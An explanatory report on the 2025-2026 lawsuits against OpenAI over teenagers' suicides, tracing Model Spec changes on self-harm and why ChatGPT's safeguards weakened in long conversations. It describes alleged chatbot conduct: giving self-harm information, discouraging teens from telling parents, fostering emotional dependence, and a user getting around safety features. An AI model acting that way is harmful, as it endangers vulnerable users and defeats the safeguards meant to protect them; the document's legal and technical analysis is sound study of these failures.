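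In their original complaint, the Raines mainly accused OpenAI of rushing the release of GPT-4o. They alleged that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. On 22 October 2025 they added the allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its written rules on self-harm before Adam died. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amendment, says it "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", meaning that OpenAI is now accused of removing protections on purpose rather than ignoring a danger.

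The new theory of deliberate wrongdoing could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time, because a jury that accepts it may punish the company as well as compensate the family. It is also harder to prove, because the Raines now need evidence of why OpenAI changed its rules, rather than dates showing that its tests were too short.

### The suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned deaths, and the only minor who died was Amaurie Lacey, 17. His father, Cedric Lacey, alleges that Amaurie turned to ChatGPT for help and that it made him dependent and depressed, then gave him information about how to end his life. The complaint calls his death "neither an accident nor a coincidence" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and blames a decision by OpenAI and Altman to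 cut safety testing short. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. Cedric Lacey wants money and a court order that would change the product, according to Tech Justice Law.

The other three people who died were adults. The remaining plaintiffs survived and allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. One of them, Allan Brooks of Ontario, says he had used ChatGPT without trouble for more than two years before it changed without warning.

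In a memorandum that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers wrote that all seven suits, and the Raines', concerned GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs can therefore examine the same tests, the same design decisions and many of the same OpenAI employees. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) raised the possibility of a mass tort, in which many people sue over injuries from one product.

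The cases have a common core, but the people in them differ. A 17-year-old who had asked for help and a 48-year-old who came to believe a delusion may have encountered the same flattering behaviour, but each plaintiff still has to show how it affected a particular person.

### What the families have to prove

The Raines brought seven claims, and most of the later suits use nearly the same list.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs must show |
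|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unsafe, however careful the company had been |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew about or could have discovered |
| Negligence, in design or in warnings | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken |
| Unfair competition | The company did business in an unlawful, unfair or deceptive way |
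| Wrongful death | The company's wrongdoing caused the death, and the family suffered a loss |
| Survival action | The person who died would have had a claim, which the family now pursues |

Design defect is the most attractive claim for a family because they don't have to prove carelessness. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A parent who lets a child use a homework helper doesn't expect it to discuss suicide methods. OpenAI could answer that customers also expect a chatbot to talk about painful subjects, and that no design would satisfy both a novelist and the parent of a child at risk.

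This rule, called strict liability, applies only to products. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and they are unlikely to extend strict liability to language models, according to the same article. Some people call product liability law "highly punitive" (George Mason University, 2026), which explains why companies resist having their software classed as a product. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service. One reason to see it that way is that each user receives a conversation tailored to them, which resembles advice more than a manufactured good. The families reply that OpenAI, like a manufacturer, makes one set of design decisions, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and ships the result to hundreds of millions of people.

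Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the negligence claims survive, because providers of services must also take reasonable care. The families would then have to show what a careful company would have done at the time. OpenAI's testing schedule, its flagged messages and its competitors' safeguards would matter most on that question.

The failure-to-warn claim is easier to understand and possibly easier to prove. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards could weaken during a long conversation, it could have told parents. But the family must also persuade a jury that a warning would have changed what happened, and people ignore most software warnings. A warning to parents would have been more likely to help, since a parent who knows the danger can take the app away.

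The unfair competition claim rests on a California consumer law. That law lets a court order a company to change a business practice or return customers' money, but not to pay compensation for a death. The claim may still be important to families who want OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

Lacey and the three other families who sued that November over deaths added the argument that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal ban on deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. The obstacle is proving that OpenAI acted deliberately. Nobody suggests that an OpenAI employee wanted a teenager to die, so the families would have to tie the intent to the model's replies or to its designers' decisions.

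### How OpenAI defends itself

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death "a tragedy" but said that a full reading of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause it (Insurance Journal, 2025). Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said that he was taking a medicine that can worsen such thoughts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

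Causation is probably OpenAI's best defence. Suicide rarely has one cause, and a jury can't observe what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Many people talk to a chatbot because they are already at risk, so a death after months of conversation does not prove that the conversation contributed to it. But to prove causation under California law, the families generally have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. A person's existing vulnerability doesn't rule out a claim, and the Raines would argue that OpenAI's systems had months of flagged messages showing how vulnerable Adam was.

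The company also argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This is important evidence that the chatbot did not only encourage him. It is also consistent with the Raines' figures, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and give harmful information in another. The significance of the referrals depends on whether they came when he was in most danger and on what ChatGPT wrote next. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI gave the court full transcripts under seal and accused the family of quoting "selective portions" of the chats. Outsiders can't check either side's selection while the transcripts remain sealed.

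OpenAI also blames misuse. Its rules require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and the company says Adam broke its terms and got around its safety features. OpenAI can fairly ask why it should pay damages when a user gets around barriers to a use it forbids. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, found it amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The defence is weaker if the company could foresee the misuse. Teenagers routinely ignore terms of service, and ChatGPT's memory recorded Adam's age.

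OpenAI also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. The 1996 US law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network, for instance, when a user posts a lie. The strongest version of OpenAI's argument is that a model has no knowledge of its own and rearranges what other people have written in response to what the user types. The weakness is that ChatGPT itself composed the sentences Adam read, and OpenAI had trained it to prefer some answers over others.

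Section 230 and the free speech defence can conflict, because a company presents the chatbot's words as somebody else's information under the first and may present them as its own expression under the second. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, and a company can avoid some of the conflict by relying on its users' right to hear the speech, as Character.AI did. But a judge who finds that the model's replies are OpenAI's own speech will be less inclined to treat them as someone else's content.

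J. Eli Wade-Scott, another lawyer for the Raines, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift the liability. The Raines' strongest response to all of these defences is their allegation that the system registered both the danger and the user's age but carried on. OpenAI can best counter that the full record also shows a long illness and more than 100 attempts to direct him to people who could help.

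### The California cases in December 2026

California allows one judge to manage related suits from different counties. The suits remain separate, and the judge can still hold separate trials. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which has its own case against OpenAI, opposed it.

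Murphy's order does not give the Raines' reasons, but they stood to lose time. They had sued more than two months before the November plaintiffs, and the order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, nobody could ask the court to rule on disputes over evidence or on whether a complaint was legally sound. Coordinating the cases means OpenAI's employees won't have to answer the same questions in a dozen separate suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 people from the company, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight suits alone.

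By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The complaint alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. His father alleges that when Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone. He also alleges that in April, Mathias said he wanted social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT helped him schedule them.

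The Habib case could become important because of when Mathias died. Adam Raine died before OpenAI had introduced any parental controls. Mathias died a year later, after the company had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and had announced several fixes. OpenAI can't easily argue that the danger was still unforeseeable, but it may be able to argue more easily than in 2025 that it had taken reasonable steps.

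Others can still sue in federal court despite the state cases. In 2026 Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed, although a related case was already under way in California's courts. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter". OpenAI may have to defend cases with similar facts before different judges, who could disagree about the law.

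As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that ChatGPT or Character.AI caused a teenager's death, that either product was defective, or that OpenAI acted negligently. No court has finally decided whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects a chatbot's replies to a suicidal user. So far, the plaintiffs have won rulings on which claims may continue and where. None of the coordinated cases seems to have reached a jury.

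### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own states' courts. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

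The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by saying ChatGPT was safe when the company had reason to know otherwise. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's broken promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and its rating of the app for ages 12 or 13 and over. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitated emotion served to keep users dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot.

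The states' consumer protection claims avoid the two hardest problems in the families' cases. Consumer protection laws generally cover services as well as products, so a state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product. It also doesn't have to prove that a particular conversation led to a particular death, only that the company misled people about a risk, so a state's victory would not establish that ChatGPT caused any deaths.

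OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will add more. It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productive work. Those figures are a reasonable answer to the charge that the product is generally bad for children. They are of little use to a court considering the few who use it for almost four hours a day, as Adam Raine is said to have done, because the average can be low even if some teenagers use it heavily.

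The attorneys general have a recent successful case to follow. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has taken a similar position before any settlement. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

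## Did OpenAI loosen its rules on suicide before Adam Raine died?

The Raines' charge of deliberate wrongdoing depends on what OpenAI told ChatGPT to do about suicide, and when. OpenAI's written rules support part of the charge, because the company stopped recommending a flat refusal and told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation. But no published Model Spec from those years allowed ChatGPT to help with a suicide, and the February 2025 revision changed less than the Raines allege.

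### The wording from 2022 to 2026

The oldest text is a set of behaviour guidelines from July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers reproduce a passage from the guidelines in the amended complaint. The passage lists seven kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, malware and self-harm, for which the chatbot should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI seems to have written the guidelines for the people who composed sample answers for training, because the text uses "you" for the reader and "the Assistant" for the chatbot.

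OpenAI published the first version of its public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2024), on 8 May 2024. It contained a hard ban on helping with self-harm and a separate default for conversations about mental health. The revision of 12 February 2025 gave the ban its own heading (OpenAI, 2025), and the revision of 27 October 2025 extended it to indirect signs of risk (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. For both, the notes mention unspecified small edits but no change to the general rule on self-harm.

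| Version | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Staying in the conversation | Where self-harm sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | No instruction in the quoted passage | A list of inappropriate content, with hate, violence and malware |
| May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" | The ban is part of a hard rule on dangerous information; staying is a default |
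| February 2025 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should never change or quit the conversation" | The ban is a separate hard rule under "Take extra care in risky situations"; staying is a default |
| October 2025 | Same words, plus indirect signs of risk | "should never change or quit the conversation" | Same section, now at the highest level of authority; staying is a default |
| August 2026, the latest revision in the notes | No announced change | No announced change | No announced change, but separate principles for under-18s since December 2025 |

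OpenAI illustrated the ban with the same example in all three Specs quoted here. A user asks for suicide methods, and in the correct reply the assistant declines and points the user to help. From February 2025, the sample reply also includes a crisis number and ends with an offer to keep listening.

Another example shows what OpenAI meant by quitting. A user admits to thinking about suicide, and the chatbot says it isn't comfortable with the subject and suggests talking about something else. OpenAI marks that answer as a violation.

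The February 2025 revision also softened the advice on crisis services for ordinary conversations about mental health and made it stricter for emergencies. In May 2024, OpenAI had told the assistant to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources "when applicable". In February, it asked the assistant to "gently encourage" them to consider support, and crisis resources became one item in a list joined by "and/or". The assistant now always had to advise a user in imminent danger to get immediate help. OpenAI also told it not to normalise harmful behaviour.

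### How the Raines read these changes

In the amended complaint, the Raines allege that until May 2024 OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. They say that five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with an order to keep talking, and that "engagement became the primary directive".

The Raines say OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide again in February 2025. Its list of "disallowed content" then included copyrighted material and instructions for weapons, but not self-harm. According to the Raines, OpenAI had moved self-harm to a section where it only told the model to take extra care and to "try" to prevent harm. They allege a commercial motive for both changes, saying OpenAI had come to see refusals as interruptions that weakened users' attachment to ChatGPT and shortened their time on it.

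The complaint dates the end of the refusal requirement to May 2024 in its history of the rules, but to February 2025 in its design defect claim. The Raines also give two explanations for the first Spec. They argue that OpenAI wrote contradictory rules because it was rushing to release GPT-4o, and that it dropped the refusal rule as a deliberate strategy. Both could be true, since a hurried team can still make a deliberate choice, but haste is evidence of carelessness and does little to prove intent.

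### What the wording supports

The 2022 passage covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not all discussion of suicide. Asking for a method is such a request, or something close to it. But a user who writes that they can't go on isn't requesting content, and the passage contains no instruction for that message. Trainers may have applied the flat refusal to it anyway, but the quoted words don't require that, so the Raines need evidence of how OpenAI's trainers used them.

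OpenAI loosened the rule for fiction in May 2024 by dropping the word "depicts", which would cover a novelist's scene in which a character dies by suicide. This matters for safety because a user can ask for dangerous information by presenting the request as part of a story. At the same time, OpenAI added the word "enable", which covers practical information more clearly than anything in the old list. The newer wording is at least as strict on requests for methods, the subject of the most serious allegation in the case.

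The Raines have a stronger case about users who disclose suicidal thoughts, where OpenAI's policy did change in the direction they describe. The only model reply in the 2022 guidelines was a flat refusal, whether or not they required one in that situation. From May 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give such users room to feel heard and not to change the subject, so ending the conversation would have broken the rules.

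The Raines' reading of OpenAI's February 2025 rules is weaker. The phrase "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" comes from a different rule, which OpenAI illustrates with a gas leak and unsteady scaffolding. OpenAI used the words "must not" in the self-harm rule, two headings further down. The Raines acknowledge this instruction in their complaint but argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

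In the same section, OpenAI bans help with crimes and shows the assistant refusing to do a calculation for somebody who wants to build a bomb, so the section title didn't mean that the model could comply if it was careful. OpenAI put the ban on self-harm at "Platform" level, which was then the highest. The rule behind OpenAI's example of refusing to reproduce a whole book has the same rank, so the documents don't show that OpenAI ranked copyright above suicide prevention.

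The Raines can still point to one passage in the overview of the February text, where OpenAI mentions requests that require "refusal or extra caution", as if these were different treatments. OpenAI had put self-harm under "extra care". The history of the "disallowed content" list also helps them a little. In the May 2024 Spec, the rule on dangerous information covered self-harm along with biological and nuclear weapons. In February, OpenAI put dangerous information on the new list but left self-harm out. OpenAI did not literally take self-harm off such a list, because the May 2024 Spec had no rule called "disallowed content".

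There is a reasonable explanation for the separation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a review of the first Spec, had suggested splitting the rule in two because one half needed to be much harder to get around than the other. The split also closed a gap in how the rule covered text supplied by users. In May 2024 OpenAI told the assistant never to refuse to translate, summarise or analyse such text, even if a hard rule would otherwise forbid the result. In February 2025 it limited this exception to certain categories of content that did not include self-harm, so on paper ChatGPT now had to apply the ban to self-harm material that a user had pasted in.

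### Whether the dates fit

The Raines say ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with Adam in January 2025. OpenAI published the second revision on 12 February, so it can't have started those discussions, though any changes that came with it could have made them worse.

However, publication dates show only roughly when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI says the Spec in many ways describes how its models already behave, as well as setting a target for future ones. ChatGPT may therefore have behaved in some of the ways the February text describes before it was published. Because the Spec can also be up to three months ahead of the model, a change published in February might have reached ChatGPT immediately, or only after Adam's death in April.

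OpenAI said in the May 2024 Model Spec that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". GPT-4o came out five days later, so the finished document can't have shaped the model's training before launch. But it could have shaped the updates OpenAI made over the following year, including the version Adam used.

OpenAI also said that it had based parts of the Spec on guidance it already used in training, and its announcement again described the document as partly a collection of existing documentation. The instruction to stay in the conversation may have been one of those parts. If so, OpenAI dropped the flat refusal before May 2024, on a date that only it knows. That would weaken the Raines' account that OpenAI made the change just before a product launch, but it would not show that the change was harmless.

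The Raines write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT with the Spec, which they compare to a "biological imperative" behind everything the chatbot does. OpenAI says it writes the Spec mainly for people to read, and that the document doesn't cover every internal policy or the monitoring around the model. That makes a change in wording weaker evidence of a change in behaviour. But OpenAI would struggle to argue in court that a stricter private rule was in force, because it also states in the February text that the public version is "fully consistent" with the behaviour it intends.

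### The Raines' best replies

The Raines' most persuasive argument is that two of ChatGPT's instructions, to keep talking about self-harm and never to reinforce it, form an "unresolvable contradiction."

Under OpenAI's written rules, the ban on enabling self-harm takes priority over the default of staying in the conversation when the two conflict. Often they don't conflict, as OpenAI's own example of a refusal shows.

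But a model trained on scored answers doesn't necessarily apply a ranking of rules the way a careful lawyer would. The supportive default applies whenever a user sounds unhappy, while the ban applies only when the model detects that an answer would encourage or enable self-harm. Over months of sad but ambiguous messages, the default would apply to nearly every reply and the ban to few. The model could therefore learn to respond warmly far more reliably than it learns to detect danger.

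The Raines cite a reply from April 2025, in which ChatGPT sympathised with Adam's wish to spare his parents from guilt and offered to help him write to them. They argue that the reply follows a pattern set by the Spec, which is to acknowledge the feeling, reassure the user and keep the conversation going. The reply does fit that pattern, but it also breaks the Spec, because OpenAI had forbidden encouraging self-harm and normalising harmful behaviour. The exchange is therefore good evidence that a supportive manner can persist when the limits on it fail, though it does little to show that OpenAI wanted such answers.

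The Raines also blame the instruction to "assume best intentions". They argue that ChatGPT could not refuse requests about suicide if it was not allowed to find out whether a request was about suicide. OpenAI had such an instruction from the start, but the first Spec also told the assistant to ask questions if a request was "markedly unclear", so it is harder to argue that this version banned asking about intent. The ban appears in the February 2025 text, in the rule on illegal behaviour, and covers only questions asked to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI can argue that the ban never applied to self-harm.

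Even so, a model that learns to give users the benefit of the doubt in one area may do the same in another. That helps a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting, but it is dangerous for a teenager who hides the reason for a question, particularly if earlier messages have already revealed it. The Raines say ChatGPT kept responding as if Adam's motives were innocent, even though its memory held months of evidence to the contrary.

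Their remaining argument is that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. The timing is equally consistent with a change in the model after 12 February and with Adam's illness getting worse, and one person's record can't separate these explanations. According to the complaint, his daily use had been growing since December, when it was less than an hour.

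The Raines would have much better evidence if OpenAI's data showed that conversations about self-harm became longer or more frequent across many accounts soon after a change in training. They allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, so a rise in the total number of these conversations would mean little unless it was faster than the growth in users.

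### Should a chatbot stay in the conversation?

The Raines' lawyers argue that the safest response to Adam would sometimes have been to end the exchange and direct him to real help. A group of clinicians made a related recommendation in an open letter of 17 September 2025, which the amended complaint quotes. They recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by immediately stating that it is not human and "cannot provide the support you need", then asking the user to contact somebody they trust or call a crisis line.

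OpenAI's rules discourage a message very close to the one the clinicians asked for. Since May 2024, OpenAI's examples of bad answers to a suicidal user have included one in which the chatbot says it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a hotline number. The answer OpenAI prefers includes the same hotline but begins with sympathy and several sentences about the user's feelings.

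Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that more than 170 clinicians from a network run by OpenAI were given over 1,800 model responses and advised on safer behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* presents ChatGPT as a "supportive space" where people can work through their feelings and be guided to friends, family or a professional. OpenAI had already decided to keep ChatGPT in such conversations when the clinicians advised it, so their involvement doesn't show that they would all have made the same choice.

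The case for staying in the conversation is that a flat refusal can feel like a rejection to someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, possibly for the first time. They may close the app and tell nobody else. Crisis counsellors don't hang up on a suicidal caller, and a hotline number is more likely to be useful if the person still feels like talking.

Unlike ChatGPT, a counsellor has training and a supervisor, and can send help. In the February 2025 text, OpenAI classed contacting the police on behalf of a user frightened by a stranger outside as "overstepping", and it separately told the assistant never to message other people on its own initiative. There are good reasons for both limits, since a chatbot that calls the police by mistake can do serious harm. But under these limits and the instruction never to quit, ChatGPT had to keep listening and could suggest help, but couldn't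 bring anyone else in. A person may also feel less need to tell a parent or doctor after telling a chatbot.

The clinicians and OpenAI disagree less than they appear to. As quoted in the complaint, the clinicians' letter calls for an immediate referral but doesn't require the chatbot to stop responding afterward. OpenAI's rules also call for a referral, but a gentler one, with more discretion about when to give it. A chatbot could refuse all information about methods, give the referral immediately and remain available. It is harder to decide what the chatbot should do when a user has ignored nine referrals and wants to continue. "Never change or quit" is a poor answer because it treats the tenth disclosure like the first.

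Neither side has evidence about what happens to users afterwards. The letter is a professional recommendation, and OpenAI's clinicians judged the quality of answers. Finding out which approach leads more people to seek help would require following consenting users over time, which is difficult to do ethically with people at risk.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

OpenAI published its next revision of the self-harm rule five days after the Raines filed the amended complaint. At the beginning of that month, it had already updated ChatGPT's model to recognise distress better, so the amended complaint can't have prompted both changes.

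OpenAI's main addition requires the same supportive and cautious response when a user doesn't state the danger openly but the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", such as a remark that everyone would be better off without them. In a new example, somebody who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that could be used for self-harm. The correct reply expresses concern and gives crisis resources, while the wrong one offers brief sympathy and then names some shops.

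This gives some support to the Raines' complaint about best intentions. A model that assumed an innocent purpose would have named the shops, and the earlier rule on self-harm didn't plainly forbid that. Companies often clarify rules they haven't broken, so the addition doesn't prove that the old wording caused harm, but it does show that OpenAI thought the wording needed more on indirect signals. OpenAI later changed its policies and training again so that ChatGPT would connect warning signs from different points in a conversation.

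OpenAI also added a rule against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Like the ban on self-harm, it has "Root" authority, a level OpenAI introduced in September 2025 for rules that even its own system messages can't override. The new rule addresses another of the Raines' allegations, that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family.

OpenAI did not restore the flat refusal, although the Raines had written shortly before that all its other measures were cosmetic without a bright-line rule. It also kept the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation" word for word. That December, OpenAI moved somewhat closer to the clinicians' letter in its rules for teenagers. It told ChatGPT to encourage them to involve parents and other trusted adults when there is a credible risk, and to refuse to help them conceal harm. The American Psychological Association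 reviewed an early draft of these principles, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

### How closely ChatGPT followed the rules

If the Raines' quotations from the chats are accurate and fair, ChatGPT repeatedly broke the rule against enabling self-harm, under both the May 2024 and the February 2025 wording. So the rules alone can't explain what happened. OpenAI admitted in the February text that "production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and it repeated the sentence in October.

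The amended complaint cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when each test was a single prompt and 73.5% in conversations of several exchanges, although the same written ban applied in both tests.

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI concluded that newer models follow the Spec better, and that only a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests are useful for spotting broad trends, but a few examples per rule can't measure failures that occur once in thousands of conversations, which are the ones that matter for suicide.

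ChatGPT's answers also improved without a return to flat refusals. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, Becker's Behavioral Health reports. Throughout that period, OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation, so this instruction doesn't make harmful answers inevitable. But about half of the undesired answers remained, and the comparison can't show whether flat refusals would have removed more.

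The instructions OpenAI gave its trainers between 2022 and 2025, and the scores those trainers gave to answers about suicide, could settle the Raines' allegation. If trainers marked answers down for ending a conversation but rarely for missing a warning sign, the Raines could show that OpenAI had loosened the safeguard in practice while keeping the ban in writing. If trainers severely marked down any help with self-harm, the failure would be that the training didn't hold up in use.

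OpenAI favours the explanation that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. The Raines call this a distraction from the rule change because, they say, ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange of a chat.

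## Why did safeguards fail in long conversations?

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT gives a suicide hotline when somebody first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that breaks its rules. The company did not say how long a conversation had to be before this happened, how often it happened, or why.

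Safeguards may fail in long conversations because of the length alone or because of the content, and most of the likely explanations concern the content. Several months of despairing conversation might change ChatGPT's answer to a suicidal remark a lot, while several months of chemistry homework would probably have little effect.

### What builds up over a long conversation

One explanation is that companies trained their models mostly on short exchanges. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on prompts that its developer supplies. If the prompts about suicide are usually single alarming messages, the model learns to answer those but gets little practice with the same message three months into a conversation, after tens of thousands of words about other things. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety training and safety testing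 both often use isolated messages. This explanation fits OpenAI's wording well, but outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI's post gives no figures on the length of its training conversations.

A model also continues the patterns it finds in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. Its reply depends on everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. According to *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so the start of a chat soon dropped out. GPT-4o's window was about 30 times as large. Continuing patterns is useful when a user supplies three sample product descriptions and wants a fourth. But after weeks of hopeless messages and intimate, sympathetic replies, the most likely next reply is another in the same mood.

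Grok's antisemitic threads followed a similar loop, but faster. Nicholls and colleagues also cite earlier research on deliberate attacks showing that earlier text can override safety training, and that the effect grows predictably as such text accumulates. The text that builds up in a distressed teenager's conversation may affect the model in the same way, even though the teenager isn't attacking it.

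The model also has to infer what kind of conversation it is in. OpenAI gave the example of a user who says they can drive around the clock because they believe they are invincible after two nights without sleep. ChatGPT might "infer play" and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. Nicholls and colleagues found an extreme form of the same weakness in Grok 4.1 Fast, which seemed to respond to the genre of a message. When a user described a malevolent figure in the mirror, Grok said the haunting was real and prescribed a ritual involving an iron nail and a psalm.

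An academic framing can also hide danger. According to Edelson PC's complaint, Adam Raine once wrote that he saw life as meaningless and asked what his philosophy would be called, and ChatGPT classified it as absurdism and existential nihilism. That answer would suit a philosophy student. Novelists and students often ask about dark subjects, so a chatbot that treated every such question as a sign of personal distress would wrongly refuse many of them. But in a long chat, the model may keep to the original framing after the user's messages have stopped fitting it.

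Starting a new chat may not clear the problems of a long conversation, because ChatGPT's memory saves personal details and uses them in later chats. The complaint says that OpenAI turned this feature on by default. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Memory should also be able to protect people, since a model can respond more carefully if it has stored a user's age and earlier suicidal remarks. But in its August post, OpenAI said it was still researching how to make sure that a disclosure in one chat led to an appropriate response in the next. Memory at that time could therefore carry the intimacy of earlier chats into a new one, even though the model might not respond reliably to earlier warning signs.

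The classifiers that scan messages have a different weakness, which simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose that one user in a thousand is at serious risk, and that a certain kind of bleak remark is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. After one remark, the chance that the user is at risk is still only about 1 in 500, and a classifier would be right to let it pass. After ten such remarks, if each is independent evidence, the chance is about one half. A classifier that scores every message alone will see ten weak signals and never raise an alarm. (Real remarks from one person aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise.)

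*SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well language models recognise suicide risk in Chinese group chats as they are given more of the conversation. Their accuracy on depressive remarks and suicidal thoughts rose steeply with more context. They recognised suicide attempts poorly at first, and much better only once they had most of the conversation. The numbers may not apply to ChatGPT, because group chats have several speakers, but recognising risk in ChatGPT conversations also requires combining evidence from different messages.

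The Raines' figures on flagged messages come from scoring each message individually. The Raines allege that OpenAI's technology could also have analysed whole conversations and would have found a clear pattern in Adam's. In its August post, OpenAI blamed only misjudged severity. It didn't announce updates to address risk that emerges over time until *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

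### The drop from 100% to 73.5%

The Raines take their two test scores for GPT-4o from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a safety report published on 7 August 2025. The same scores appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which came out two days earlier and explains what the tests measured.

The 100% comes from OpenAI's older standard test, a set of requests for content that its policies forbid. The complaint describes these as single prompts. Recent models pass nearly all of them, so OpenAI said the test no longer gave a useful signal and that it would soon stop publishing the results. The 73.5% comes from a newer set called Production Benchmarks, whose conversations are closer to real use and mostly run over many turns. In both tests, another language model grades the answers, and the score is the share it does not judge unsafe under OpenAI's policy.

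| Model | Older test, self-harm | Newer test, self-harm intent | Newer test, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
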